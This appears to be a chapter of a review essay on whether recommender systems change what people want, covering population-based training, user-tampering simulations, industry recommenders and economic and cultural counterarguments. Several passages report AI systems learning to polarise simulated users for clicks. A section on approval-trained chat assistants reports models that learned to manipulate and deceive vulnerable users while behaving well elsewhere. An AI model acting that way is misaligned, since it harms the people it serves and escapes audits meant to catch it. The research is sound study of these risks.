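Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop, a second process that compares learners and adjusts how they learn. Their outer loop was population-based training (PBT), which runs many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, PBT replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then makes small random changes to the settings that control learning. Each learner still trained only on immediate results, and the measure of performance stayed the same, but learners often failed when the population was large. They also failed more often when PBT made these replacements more often.

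Selection can reveal the incentive because it compares learners after their earlier actions have affected their rewards. Suppose one learner has cooperated for ten steps and another has defected for ten. At the tenth step the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns −1/2. PBT copies the cooperator, although the cooperator would have earned more at that step by defecting.

More surprisingly, PBT led to cooperation even when selection followed every step, leaving no longer period over which to compare results. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also relies on a correlation: a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, and so tends to have a higher reward. In their example, five learners cooperate and each earns 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, so PBT copies it over another learner. At the next step the new copy earns 1/2, because the learner it replaced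 had cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2 and PBT replaces it with a second copy. At the following step both defectors earn −1/2, because each now follows an earlier defection, while the three cooperators earn 0, so selection favours cooperation again.

Krueger and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate these explanations. In one, an outer loop adjusted a learner to maximise its total reward over one or more steps. Cooperation appeared only when the total covered more than one step, so a longer time horizon can reveal the incentive without PBT.

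The other experiment had no outer loop and used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. With γ at 0, the estimates cover only immediate rewards. If the agent's previous moves were evenly mixed, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, so defection would have the higher estimate. But an agent that usually repeats its last move mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. Its estimates for the two actions can then be nearly equal, and it may go on cooperating.

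Q-learning failed in three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in the main text, with cooperation at around 80 to 90%. Across 30 runs, including those five, it failed in ten. Some failures persisted when runs were extended from 3,000 steps to 50,000. However, the researchers had to start the agent with one artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and with cooperation as its previous move. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment proves that setting γ to 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it can't show how often Q-learning would fail in practice.

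*Scheming AIs* (2023) treats both results as part of a more general difficulty in training. It gives the deliberately unrealistic example of a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft, after which a selection process keeps the one that does best in the last game. An agent could gain by using the earlier games to prepare for the last one, even if its ordinary training treated each game separately. Ruling out such incentives would require examining the whole training process in detail.

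### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the program picks a user, and it is more likely to pick one from a loyal type. The recommender, a small neural network that learns to predict clicks, puts one type of article at the top of the page. The user then clicks on an article according to her interests.

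Two rules change the audience. First, a user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, so types that see what they like visit more often and displace the others. Second, that type's interest in the top article's subject always rises a little, and the program then rescales the type's interests, which lowers its relative interest in every other subject.

The experiment had 20 trials, each with 20 learners. Every learner in a trial started with its own copy of the same simulated audience. Krueger and colleagues ran each trial with and without PBT, using the same random numbers. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the user base changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user.

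At equal accuracy, PBT led to less shift than ordinary training below 60% and more above it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals. The comparison at equal accuracy matters more than the overall amount of drift, since a system that learns faster might drift more simply by reaching the same point sooner. The extra shift above 60% is what one would expect if selection favoured learners with easier audiences.

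Krueger and colleagues built the shift into this "extremely crude representation of reality", so they claim only that the choice of training method can increase whatever influence recommendations have. The pattern held as long as the user types started out about equally common and the rate for loyalty was higher than the rate for interests. The experiment doesn't estimate how large the effect would be outside the simulation.

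### Swapping audiences

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs several copies of an environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. If a learner sacrifices reward to improve its environment, the next learner placed there gets the benefit. Under population-based training, the first learner has then lowered its own score and raised a competitor's.

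In both unit tests, context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level under ordinary training. It also kept Q-learning from settling into cooperation in any run. With ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still reached up to 20%.

In the news simulation, swapping did not significantly change the speed or extent of the drift under PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. The copies of the audience begin alike but diverge, so a recommender that has adapted to one may be badly suited to the next. Krueger and colleagues think the method is not appropriate for this environment. A real service would face the same difficulty, since personalisation depends on what the system has learned about particular people.

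### Outer loops in working services

Most of the results above matter only if companies' systems have an outer loop, but ordinary retraining can act as one. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), YouTube's recommender in 2016 chose each video for its predicted effect on how long the user would watch in that session. Each choice was myopic in that the system picked the video with the highest prediction and did no further planning, but the prediction covered what happened after the choice.

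Retraining can then produce long-horizon behaviour, as with the listener who plays 60% of folk recommendations and 30% of hip-hop, but 90% of hip-hop after hearing one hip-hop recommendation. Suppose that a session has three recommendations and that the service mostly recommends folk, with an occasional hip-hop song. In its logs, a session of folk averages 1.8 plays, while one that starts with hip-hop and returns to folk averages 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6, or 1.5. The retrained system therefore still starts new listeners on folk. But in the same logs, people who have just heard a hip-hop recommendation usually play another, so the system now gives them more hip-hop.

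This changes the next set of logs. A session that starts with hip-hop now yields 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.1 plays, more than a folk session yields. After another round of retraining, the system recommends hip-hop from the start, although nobody programmed it to plan ahead.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* sketches a proof that repeated retraining of this kind leads to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning if the predictions become accurate enough. In practice, such predictions are hard to learn, audiences change for other reasons, and services filter and reorder recommendations to add variety. How much these complications weaken the effect was still an open question in 2024.

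Later work on other kinds of AI system supports the distinction between short-sighted training and a short-sighted measure of success. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows that training only on immediate reward removes an agent's incentive to set up later gains. The incentive can return if the immediate reward includes approval based on how the agent's actions turned out. Scoring a recommendation by predicted watch time for the whole session brings later results into the immediate score in much the same way.

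Companies have also begun to automate the tuning of recommenders. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes AI agents that propose new settings for a working recommender based on the settings that performed best before. The agents raised measures of both engagement and diversity. In *A/B Agent* (2026), an agent tests strategies on the users of a short-video shopping service and then adjusts the service. It raised the total value of goods sold by 4.829%.

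Both are outer loops that select for results. They probably have less control than PBT, because they adjust strategies and settings, whereas PBT copies everything a learner has learned. They could still favour a setting that makes users easier to please, if the trial lasts long enough for users to change and the same users keep that setting throughout. Engagement and sales would then rise, but they would also rise if the new setting merely matched existing tastes better.

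### Learning and steering

A separate line of research gives a mathematical form to the choice between predicting users better and changing them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. Building on this work, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the expected error of a new model into two parts:

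error after release = error on present data + (error on the data it produces − error on present data)

They call reducing the first part "learning" and reducing the second "steering." Suppose that a new recommender mispredicts 32% of today's users' choices, compared with 30% for the recommender it would replace. After its release, users change and its error falls to 20%. The first part is 32 and the second is 20 − 32 = −12, for a sum of 20. The new recommender predicts today's users slightly less accurately than the old one, so its entire advantage comes from steering. A company that measured only the error after release would record a large improvement.

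Perdomo and colleagues also call a model performatively stable if it is the best available for the data that its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, including that the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because its data give no reason to change it, even if a different model would have a lower error after release.

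Adorno's song publisher is in a similar position, because its sales figures cover only the standard songs it chose to promote. The publisher can produce this kind of stability just by responding sensibly to figures that its own choices have shaped, even if it has no incentive to alter anyone's taste. Stability is therefore a closer match than hidden incentives for the frozen standards Adorno described.

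Real tastes also depend on what people heard last month or last year. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to data that depend on the whole history of earlier models, with music platforms as an example. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) studied repeated retraining in a simulated shop based on Amazon data. Individual customers came to buy a wider variety of goods, but purchases overall became concentrated on a few popular items, and under some recommenders customers' purchases became more alike. These changes in purchases do not necessarily mean that the simulated customers' preferences changed.

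Steering may also make it harder for a company to learn about people outside its audience. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the worst case they consider, an app's existing users behave as it predicted while the wider population does the opposite. A streaming service could then predict very accurately what the listeners it has shaped will do, but be badly wrong about people who haven't joined yet.

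## User tampering: how a long-horizon recommender learns to change opinions

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an early and blunt version of the claim that recommenders gain by changing people. He writes that social media algorithms typically maximise clicks, and argues that the real solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to show people what they already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so an algorithm gets more clicks by making its users more extreme. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

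A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences but doubts that existing ones did. It argues that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain would probably be indistinguishable from noise or tiny compared with the gain from matching existing tastes. The post also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them about something new. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel may watch ten more of its videos without any change in her preferences. One reply cited Facebook's experiments with reinforcement learning for notifications, but conceded that a myopic method might have achieved the same result.

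Russell's 2019 statement also omits the condition that the system has a long-term objective. A myopic system can maximise clicks without any incentive to change the user. Russell includes this condition in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he writes that the algorithms learn to manipulate people "in pursuit of their long-term objective". He is also more cautious there about politics, and says only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation.

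A system that maximises clicks needs users who click more, rather than users who are merely predictable. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns the service nothing. Kasirzadeh and Evans formalised this version of the problem, which they call user tampering, in a paper they first circulated in 2021 and published in 2023.

### From recommendation to opinion to click

Kasirzadeh and Evans use a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect a system's decisions to its rewards through what those decisions affect. In the simplest diagram of a recommender, a recommendation affects the record of the user's clicks, and the record determines the reward. But Alice and Bob, the two students with identical records and different interests, would respond differently to the next article, so something outside the record must also affect the clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans add it as a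 variable, θ (theta), which stands for the user's preferences, opinions and interests.

Two arrows connect θ to the rest. One runs from θ to the user's next clicks, and the other runs from each recommendation to θ at the following step, because what people read affects what they think. Kasirzadeh and Evans do not say how strong this second effect is, only that it exists. Together the arrows create a route that the simple diagram lacked:

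recommendation now → user's opinions → clicks on later recommendations → later reward

The system never observes θ and needs no model of it. It only has to learn, by trial and error, which sequences of recommendations bring in more clicks.

A route of this kind means that the system can affect its reward by way of the user's opinions. If some particular change in those opinions would also raise the reward it expects, the system has what Kasirzadeh and Evans call an instrumental goal to bring that change about. They build two definitions on this:

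- User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if it has an instrumental goal to affect the user's opinions at one or more steps.
- A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions.

Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguished between an incentive that is present and one that a learner pursues. Kasirzadeh and Evans add a way to tell, at least in principle, whether a system pursues the incentive. A programmer can switch off the system's effect on opinions in a simulation and retrain it.

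The definition of exploiting covers more than the word "tampering" suggests, because it doesn't mention harm. Suppose a music service learns to play a listener's favourite song less often so that she won't tire of it. Few people would object, but the service meets the definition, because it would have learned to play the song constantly if repetition had no effect on her taste. Kasirzadeh and Evans give a less innocent example. A recommender learns to show posts about a certain singer to people with no interest in her, because her fans' engagement with them is unusually high and some of these people will become fans and click on later posts. Adorno's song publisher did much the same by plugging a song on the radio, but had to do it to everyone at once.

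### Why this is not reward tampering

Researchers had already named a problem that looks similar, reward function tampering, in which an agent changes the rule that scores it instead of doing what the rule should reward. A recommender would do this if it altered its own click counter to record a click for every post. Tom Everitt and colleagues had suggested that manipulating users might be a form of reward function tampering, which is a natural suggestion because the user's response determines whether the recommender earns a reward.

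Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree, because tampering with the user does not change the recommender's reward function, which is a fixed rule that turns clicks into numbers. The user is part of the environment the system acts in. When her opinions change, the same recommendation leads to different clicks, and the rule still counts those clicks correctly. They suggest "transition tampering" as the more accurate description, because the change affects the probability of moving from one state to the next.

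The distinction matters because remedies for reward tampering don't carry over to user tampering. Those remedies assume that the variable they protect has no direct effect on the next state the agent observes. In a recommender, the user's opinions must affect that state, because it records what she clicked on. Designers could remove the connection only by hiding users' responses from the system, which would leave it nothing to learn from. Reward tampering also presupposes a correct setting that stays the same whatever the agent does, so that departures from it can be identified. A user's opinions provide no such standard, because every recommendation may affect them.

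### A simulated political feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a political feed to test whether an ordinary algorithm would learn to get clicks by changing users' opinions. In each session, the system makes 30 recommendations to one user, each a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Its only inputs are how many posts from each source it has shown in the session and how many of them the user clicked on. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the end of the session counts almost as much as one at the start.

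Five users took part, each with a starting probability of clicking on a post from each source:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A user's click probabilities change only when she receives a post from the opposing side. When a left-wing user receives a right-wing post, her probability of clicking on left-wing posts rises by a random amount between 1% and 10% of its current value. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the same way, becoming more likely to click on right-wing ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and others, who found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation. They capped the probabilities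 at 0.75 because it seemed unrealistic for a user to click on every post from her own side.

They trained the system with Q-learning, the algorithm that sometimes failed the myopia test of Krueger and colleagues. Large services would need a version that uses neural networks, but the plain version provably converges on the best policy, so training would not end with a harmless second-best one. They then ran 10,000 sessions with each user to see what the system had learned.

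The recommender learned a three-stage sequence for the four partisan users. For roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it showed her centrist and left-wing posts, and her clicks revealed which side she was on. For about the next quarter, it showed her mostly right-wing posts, which she seldom clicked on. It spent the second half showing her left-wing posts, which she now clicked on more often than she would have at the start. With right-wing users, it did the same with the sides reversed. The same sequence of profiling, polarising and serving appeared with four new users who were not included in training, such as an extreme left-winger with a starting click probability of 0.5 for her own side's posts and 0.05 for posts from the other sources.

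The system recommended posts to the centrist roughly in proportion to his initial preferences. The simulation's rule for changing opinions applies only to left- and right-wing users, so no recommendation could change his. He is a useful control because the polarising phase disappeared where recommendations had no effect on opinions. But since the rule excludes centrists, the simulation has no bearing on whether real ones are harder to polarise.

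### What polarising a user earns

A simplified calculation shows why the sequence produces more clicks. Suppose the system has already identified the user as the strong left-winger. If it shows her thirty left-wing posts, each with a 0.4 probability of a click, it gets 12 clicks on average. If it shows her ten right-wing posts first, at 0.1 each, it gets only one click from them. But if those ten posts raise her probability of clicking on left-wing posts to the cap of 0.75, the remaining twenty posts yield 15 clicks, for a total of 16.

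These figures slightly overstate the tamperer's total. The average increase per opposing post in the simulation is 5.5%, so ten posts typically raise 0.4 to about 0.68. The total is then about 14.7, still well above 12.

Showing the first right-wing post lowers expected clicks by 0.3, because its click probability is 0.1 and a left-wing post's would have been 0.4. It also raises the click probability of every later left-wing post by 0.022, so at least fourteen of them must follow to make up the loss. A myopic system would therefore never show it, and a long-horizon system would lose clicks by showing it near the end of a session.

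The advantage shrinks once the system has to identify the user's political leaning first. If it spends a quarter of the session alternating centrist and left-wing posts to profile the user, then a quarter on right-wing posts and half on left-wing ones, the strong left-winger clicks about 11.6 times. If it showed only left-wing posts after profiling, she would click about 10.9 times, so the polarising phase adds less than one click per session.

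Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learned policy with a crude rule that recommends posts at random for the first third of the session and then always picks the source with the best record so far. The two earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because the algorithm consistently arrived at the polarising policy when retrained, even though harmless policies were nearly as good. The result also gives some reason for hope, because a company in this position would lose little by ruling out the polarising policy.

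The crude rule still does some harm. About a third of its random posts come from the opposing side, which is enough to raise a strong left-winger's probability from 0.4 to about 0.48. The rule polarises her without exploiting user tampering, because it would follow the same steps if posts had no effect on her.

### How much the simulation can establish

Kasirzadeh and Evans call their polarising rule a significant simplification and say that they wanted an environment in which tampering was possible, not an accurate model of politics. Their result therefore shows only that if opposing posts make partisans click more on their own side, an ordinary algorithm can discover and use this effect. The system was given neither the rule nor the users' politics, so the discovery is a real finding, although the size of the effect is an assumption.

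Two features of the simulated users probably make tampering easier than it would be with people. Their click probabilities can rise but never fall, so polarisation doesn't wear off. They also stay for all 30 posts, however little they like them. If each right-wing post instead gave the strong left-winger a 5% chance of closing the app, she would have only a 60% chance of still being there after ten of them. The plan that yielded 14.7 clicks would then yield about 9, fewer than the 12 the system could get by showing her left-wing posts. A service whose users can leave therefore has a reason not to annoy them, even if it might gain clicks later from those who stay.

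The simulation also represents an opinion only as a probability of clicking. A real left-winger who clicks on more left-wing posts after a run of right-wing ones may have become more extreme, or she may just be relieved to see something she agrees with.

Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude from the diagram and the simulation that a media recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly commercially unviable. A long-horizon system whose reward depends on users' behaviour must observe that behaviour. Users' behaviour depends on their opinions, and the system's recommendations affect those opinions. Designers can avoid this by giving up the long horizon, but then they have little reason to use reinforcement learning. Otherwise they must choose a reward unrelated to engagement, which companies are unlikely to do.

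This argument is too quick to infer a goal from a possible route. By their own account, an instrumental goal requires both a route through the user's opinions and some change in those opinions that would raise the reward. The diagram shows only the route, and the example of the centrist shows that a system can have nothing to gain by taking it. Whether a real service has something to gain depends on how people respond to what it shows them, which can't be determined from a diagram. Their prediction about commercial rewards is better supported.

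### What companies now reward

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls YouTube's system the cleanest public case of reinforcement learning in a large working recommender. The system chose among roughly a million videos, and its designers, who described it in 2019, judged it by how long people spent watching. It had limited control over what people saw, because it was one of several systems that nominated candidates, and a separate model decided what appeared on the page. It could also find out how people responded to a video only by showing it to real people, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans's system could run as many simulated sessions as it needed. A system that learns mainly from logs will find a three-stage strategy only if the logs already contain something close to it.

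Such obstacles have kept reinforcement learning from taking over. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) lists extremely sparse feedback, uncertainty about what to reward and the difficulty of evaluating a system before release. *RecoMind* (2025) calls the move from ordinary prediction to reinforcement learning costly and risky. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), it is still common to train a system to predict short-term engagement and then show whatever scores highest.

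Even so, longer horizons are now part of ordinary practice, and the rewards are the ones that Kasirzadeh and Evans expected. The Chinese video service Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users, who average over two hours a day on it. Its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) credits one reinforcement learning reward with raising watch time by 0.21% in the main app and 0.71% in a lighter version. *SWIM* (2026) reports that a new way to choose among candidate lists of videos raised time in the app by 0.351% and seven-day retention by 0.048% in a week-long test. *xMTF* (2025) evaluates a deployed system by daily watch time, on the grounds that watch time reflects overall satisfaction. Film companies made the same inference from box-office receipts, and it is no more reliable for watch time, since people can also watch for longer when they find it hard to stop.

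Some systems have goals that come closer to changing the user. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, describe one at Kuaishou that is rewarded as a relationship grows between a user and a video-maker, which may start with a click, lead to a follow, and eventually produce a paid gift. Clicks occur in about 3% of cases and gifts in 0.01%, so the system uses the common steps to help it learn about the rare ones. It adjusts how much it promotes an author's videos to a user based on information that includes how long she has watched the author and how many gifts she has sent. Li and colleagues report higher satisfaction and higher profits. When a user ends up paying an author she had never heard of, neither measure shows whether the system found someone she was always going to like or cultivated the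 attachment.

*Impatient Bandits* describes a similar aim in audio recommendation at Spotify. Its working hypothesis is that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by helping people form "item-level listening habits", meaning recurring engagement with a single piece of content. These habits resemble the attachment that Adorno thought plugging produced, although he would have disputed calling the result "satisfaction".

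The image-sharing service Pinterest has gone furthest in rewarding new interests directly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for getting users to engage with content outside their established interests. The system represents each interest as a cluster of similar images, and an image counts as new if it differs enough from all of the user's existing clusters. In training, a new image counts double if the user engages with it. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content rose by 0.18%, and time spent rose by 0.15%. Wang and colleagues chose the reward because they believe people keep coming back when the service helps them take up new interests as well as serving the ones they have.

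This is an open attempt to broaden what people do on the service to retain them. Unlike the simulated feed, the system is rewarded when the user engages with the new content itself, so it isn't rewarded for showing her things she dislikes to make something else more attractive. It also uses supervised learning from recorded behaviour, which Wang and colleagues preferred because reinforcement learning is hard to train and deploy. Another Pinterest project, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), rewards return visits to images that users have saved. Over two months, with about 12 million users in each group, it raised clicks on revisited images by 0.95% to 1.42%.

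None of these live tests found user tampering, but they couldn't easily have done so, because their measures can't distinguish a change in users' tastes from recommendations that better match existing tastes. Applying the definition of exploiting requires knowing what a system would have learned if recommendations had no effect on opinions, and no company can train on users whose opinions are unaffected. Engineers could instead look for the pattern in the simulation, in which a system repeatedly shows people items that its data suggest they dislike and then gets more reward from showing them something else. They would have to distinguish this from exploration, the ordinary practice of showing people unfamiliar items to find out whether they like them. In the simulated feed, the system showed right-wing posts to left-wing users after identifying them as left-wing, so it was not exploring their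 tastes.

The closest field evidence comes from a platform's temporary campaign. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports that a content moderation effort intended to promote social good made the platform more engaging, because the recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and kept using what it had learned afterwards. A temporary change in behaviour thus led to a lasting change in what users saw. But the platform, not the algorithm, started the campaign, and the study suggests that such interventions can reveal preferences users already had.

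### Assistants trained on approval

Chat assistants face a similar incentive when companies train them on user feedback, such as a thumbs-up. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on the approval of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when doing so earned approval. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. As in the political feed, the system's behavior depends on which user it identifies, so a random sample of a few dozen conversations might reveal nothing wrong. However, an assistant can win approval by flattering or deceiving someone in a single conversation, without changing what she wants afterwards.

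## The opposing view: audiences bring their own demand

In both Adorno's account of the hit song and Kasirzadeh and Evans's account of the political feed, a supplier, whether a publisher or an algorithm, changes what people want. Film companies in the 1940s said they only responded to what audiences wanted. Economists and media scholars have since defended that claim more carefully. They accept that people learn wants from one another, or settle for whatever comes closest to what they want, but deny that producers control those wants.

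### Learned wants

In "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith makes an argument very close to the culture industry thesis. He writes that production in rich countries creates wants in two ways. One person's purchase makes the neighbours want the same thing, and advertisers set out to create desires directly. A country therefore can't justify producing more goods by pointing to wants that production has created. Galbraith compares someone who tries to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel itself is turning. He adds that such wants can't be very urgent, because a hungry man doesn't need advertising to make him want food.

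Like Galbraith, Adorno and Horkheimer deny that a want can justify the supply that created it. But they do not conclude that the want is weak, and Adorno describes the frantic enthusiasm of swing fans. Galbraith asks whether a country needs more goods, while they ask why the goods are all alike.

Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepts Galbraith's premise that most wants are learned. People are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. But Hayek argues that if learned wants were unimportant, all art would be unimportant too. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and his own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools deliberately teach pupils to like poetry, and he doubts anyone would object.

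Hayek also distinguishes between influencing wants and determining them. Producers compete to make people like their products, and consumers also copy one another. The "joint but uncoordinated" efforts of producers are only one part of the environment that shapes tastes, and each consumer can still choose among all the offers. He concedes that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could decide what people will want.

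The example of Austen shows that a learned want can be important, but part of Galbraith's argument still holds. A woman who learns to love Austen and then reads the novels has gained something. If she was content with her old car until she saw the new model, buying the new model may only restore her contentment. She learned both wants from other people, so we can't tell from a want's origin whether it was worth creating.

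Adorno and Horkheimer can accept most of this. A teacher who introduces pupils to poetry adds to what they can enjoy, whereas the song publishers refused to promote anything outside the standard pattern. They disagree with Hayek mainly about competition. His earlier essay *The Meaning of Competition* argues that competition works even where it is far from perfect, because outsiders will enter any field that promises unusual profits unless someone stops them. If so, an outsider should sooner or later supply the music that the big publishers wrongly ignored. Adorno and Horkheimer would answer that high advertising rates kept outsiders away, and that nobody can profit from a taste that listeners have not yet acquired. Economic historians could check the claim about advertising rates. The claim about profit is too strong, since some entrepreneurs make money by creating a taste, as the first publishers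 of novels presumably did.

Recommenders weaken Hayek's defence. Thousands of musicians may compete on a streaming service, each with little influence over listeners, but one company ranks their songs for everybody. The company doesn't determine listeners' tastes either, because they can leave or hear about music elsewhere, but it does coordinate what reaches them.

### Stable tastes and growing skills

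Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, go further than Hayek and propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, both broadly defined. They think "tastes changed" is too easy an explanation because it can account for anything. They ask readers to judge the assumption of stable tastes by its usefulness, and don't claim to prove it.

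On this theory, people use goods such as records and concert tickets, along with their own time and skill, to produce what they ultimately want. Music appreciation, for example, depends on hours of listening and on musical skill, which grows with past listening. Suppose a beginner values her time at $10 an hour and needs two hours to get a certain amount of appreciation, which therefore costs her $20. After a year of practice, she needs only one hour, so the same amount costs $10. At the lower price she wants three times as much, so she listens for three hours. Only her skill has changed, although she seems to have acquired a taste for music.

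Stigler and Becker call this beneficial addiction. In a harmful addiction, past consumption makes the desired result more expensive, as when a heroin user needs more heroin to get less euphoria. They suggest distinguishing the two by how consumption responds to price. A higher price should greatly reduce consumption if the addiction is beneficial and have little effect if it is harmful. A company could in principle apply this test to a video feed by charging a small fee for each extra hour and recording how much less people watched.

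Stigler and Becker answer Galbraith by name. In their view, an advertisement changes what a consumer believes a product will do for her, not what she wants. Suppose a buyer thinks a $100 necklace will give her five units of prestige, at $20 each. If a campaign persuades her that it will give her ten, the price of prestige falls to $10 a unit and she may buy the necklace, though her desire for prestige hasn't changed. The theory applies whether or not the campaign told the truth, so it allows for deceived consumers but not for manufactured wants. It can explain a hit song in the same way. Listeners always wanted to share in something that everyone knew, and heavy promotion made one song better at providing this.

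This objection weakens Adorno's argument less than it seems to. If listening builds skill, then whoever chooses what people hear also affects which skills they acquire. After ten years of thirty-two-bar choruses, a listener can enjoy another one without effort, but she might need months to get anything out of Schoenberg. Adorno described the same effect when he wrote that listeners learn the conventions of hit songs as the natural language of music. The assumption of stable tastes also solves a problem for him. It is hard to say whether a listener is better off after her tastes have changed, because the answer may depend on whether one judges by her old tastes or her new ones. If her tastes are stable, one can ask whether more varied radio programmes would have given her more of what she always wanted.

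Stigler and Becker still disagree with Adorno about how much of this a listener chooses. Their consumer plans ahead, and may never try heroin because she foresees the addiction, while Adorno's listener comes home tired and turns on whatever is on the radio. Listening records can't settle the disagreement, because Stigler and Becker can redescribe almost any change of taste as a change in skill, price or information.

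### What audiences do with a message

Cultural studies, a field that took shape in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s, challenged the idea of a passive audience. Stuart Hall, who directed a centre for the subject in Birmingham, made an influential version of this argument in *Encoding and Decoding in the Television Discourse* (1973). Producers give a programme a meaning, but viewers interpret it using their own knowledge and experience, and may not arrive at the same meaning. Suppose a news report presents wage limits as being in the national interest. One viewer may accept this. Another may agree in general but still strike for better pay at his factory. A third may hear "class interest" whenever the newsreader says "national interest". A researcher who knows only that all three watched the report can therefore infer little about how it affected them.

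Hall's essay is theoretical, but Janice Radway, an American literary scholar, studied actual readers for *Reading the Romance* (1984). They were women in a Midwestern town, which she called Smithton, who bought romance novels on the advice of a bookseller named Dot. Radway held group discussions with sixteen regular customers, interviewed some of them at greater length and collected 42 questionnaires. She also read the novels they recommended and the ones they disliked.

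The women told Radway that reading gave them time to themselves, when husbands and children were supposed to leave them alone. They were also selective. They wanted intelligent heroines and tender heroes, objected to brutality, and sometimes read the ending first to make sure it was happy. Radway interpreted their reading as a mild protest against the demands families made on wives and mothers. But the novels also presented marriage as the answer to a woman's needs, and she suspected that reading them made the women less likely to demand changes at home.

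The women's need for rest and attention clearly did not come from publishers, but their taste for romances may have. Radway spoke to enthusiasts, most of whom relied on the same bookseller, so she could find out how they used the novels but not what they would have read if publishers had offered something else.

Adorno and Horkheimer could reply that a publisher counts the sale of a romance as demand for romances, whatever the reader makes of the book, just as a studio counts the ticket of the housewife they describe in the dark cinema. A reader's independent interpretation doesn't interrupt the circle unless it changes what people buy. The Smithton women's purchases did change to some extent, since they avoided books they expected to dislike, but they bought other romances instead.

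The philosopher Douglas Kellner argues in *T.W. Adorno and the Dialectics of Mass Culture* that Adorno's theory can't explain where the blues, jazz, reggae or punk came from, or why people liked them. Oppressed groups, working-class whites and marginalised young people often created popular music, and used it to express anger, pleasure and rebellion. Kellner adds that Adorno knew jazz mainly through mediocre radio performances and records, and that there is no evidence he ever heard it live. If new styles keep appearing outside the large companies and attracting listeners there, those companies can't be the source of all musical demand.

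Adorno could reply that the industry absorbs such styles, and Kellner agrees that it can. But Adorno would then have to give up the strong reading of the thesis, because a company can absorb only what other people have made and already enjoy. The industry could still choose which styles reach a mass audience and standardise them once they do. Kellner is equally wary of scholars who find resistance everywhere, and admits to an occasional "nightmare" that Adorno was right.

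### Far-right videos on YouTube

Much the same argument resumed in the late 2010s, when many journalists and some scholars held that YouTube's recommender was drawing moderate viewers to the far right. Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, propose instead that much of this audience already existed. Before YouTube, few broadcasters offered anything that matched this audience's views. Cheap video production increased the supply, and recommendations made the videos easier to find.

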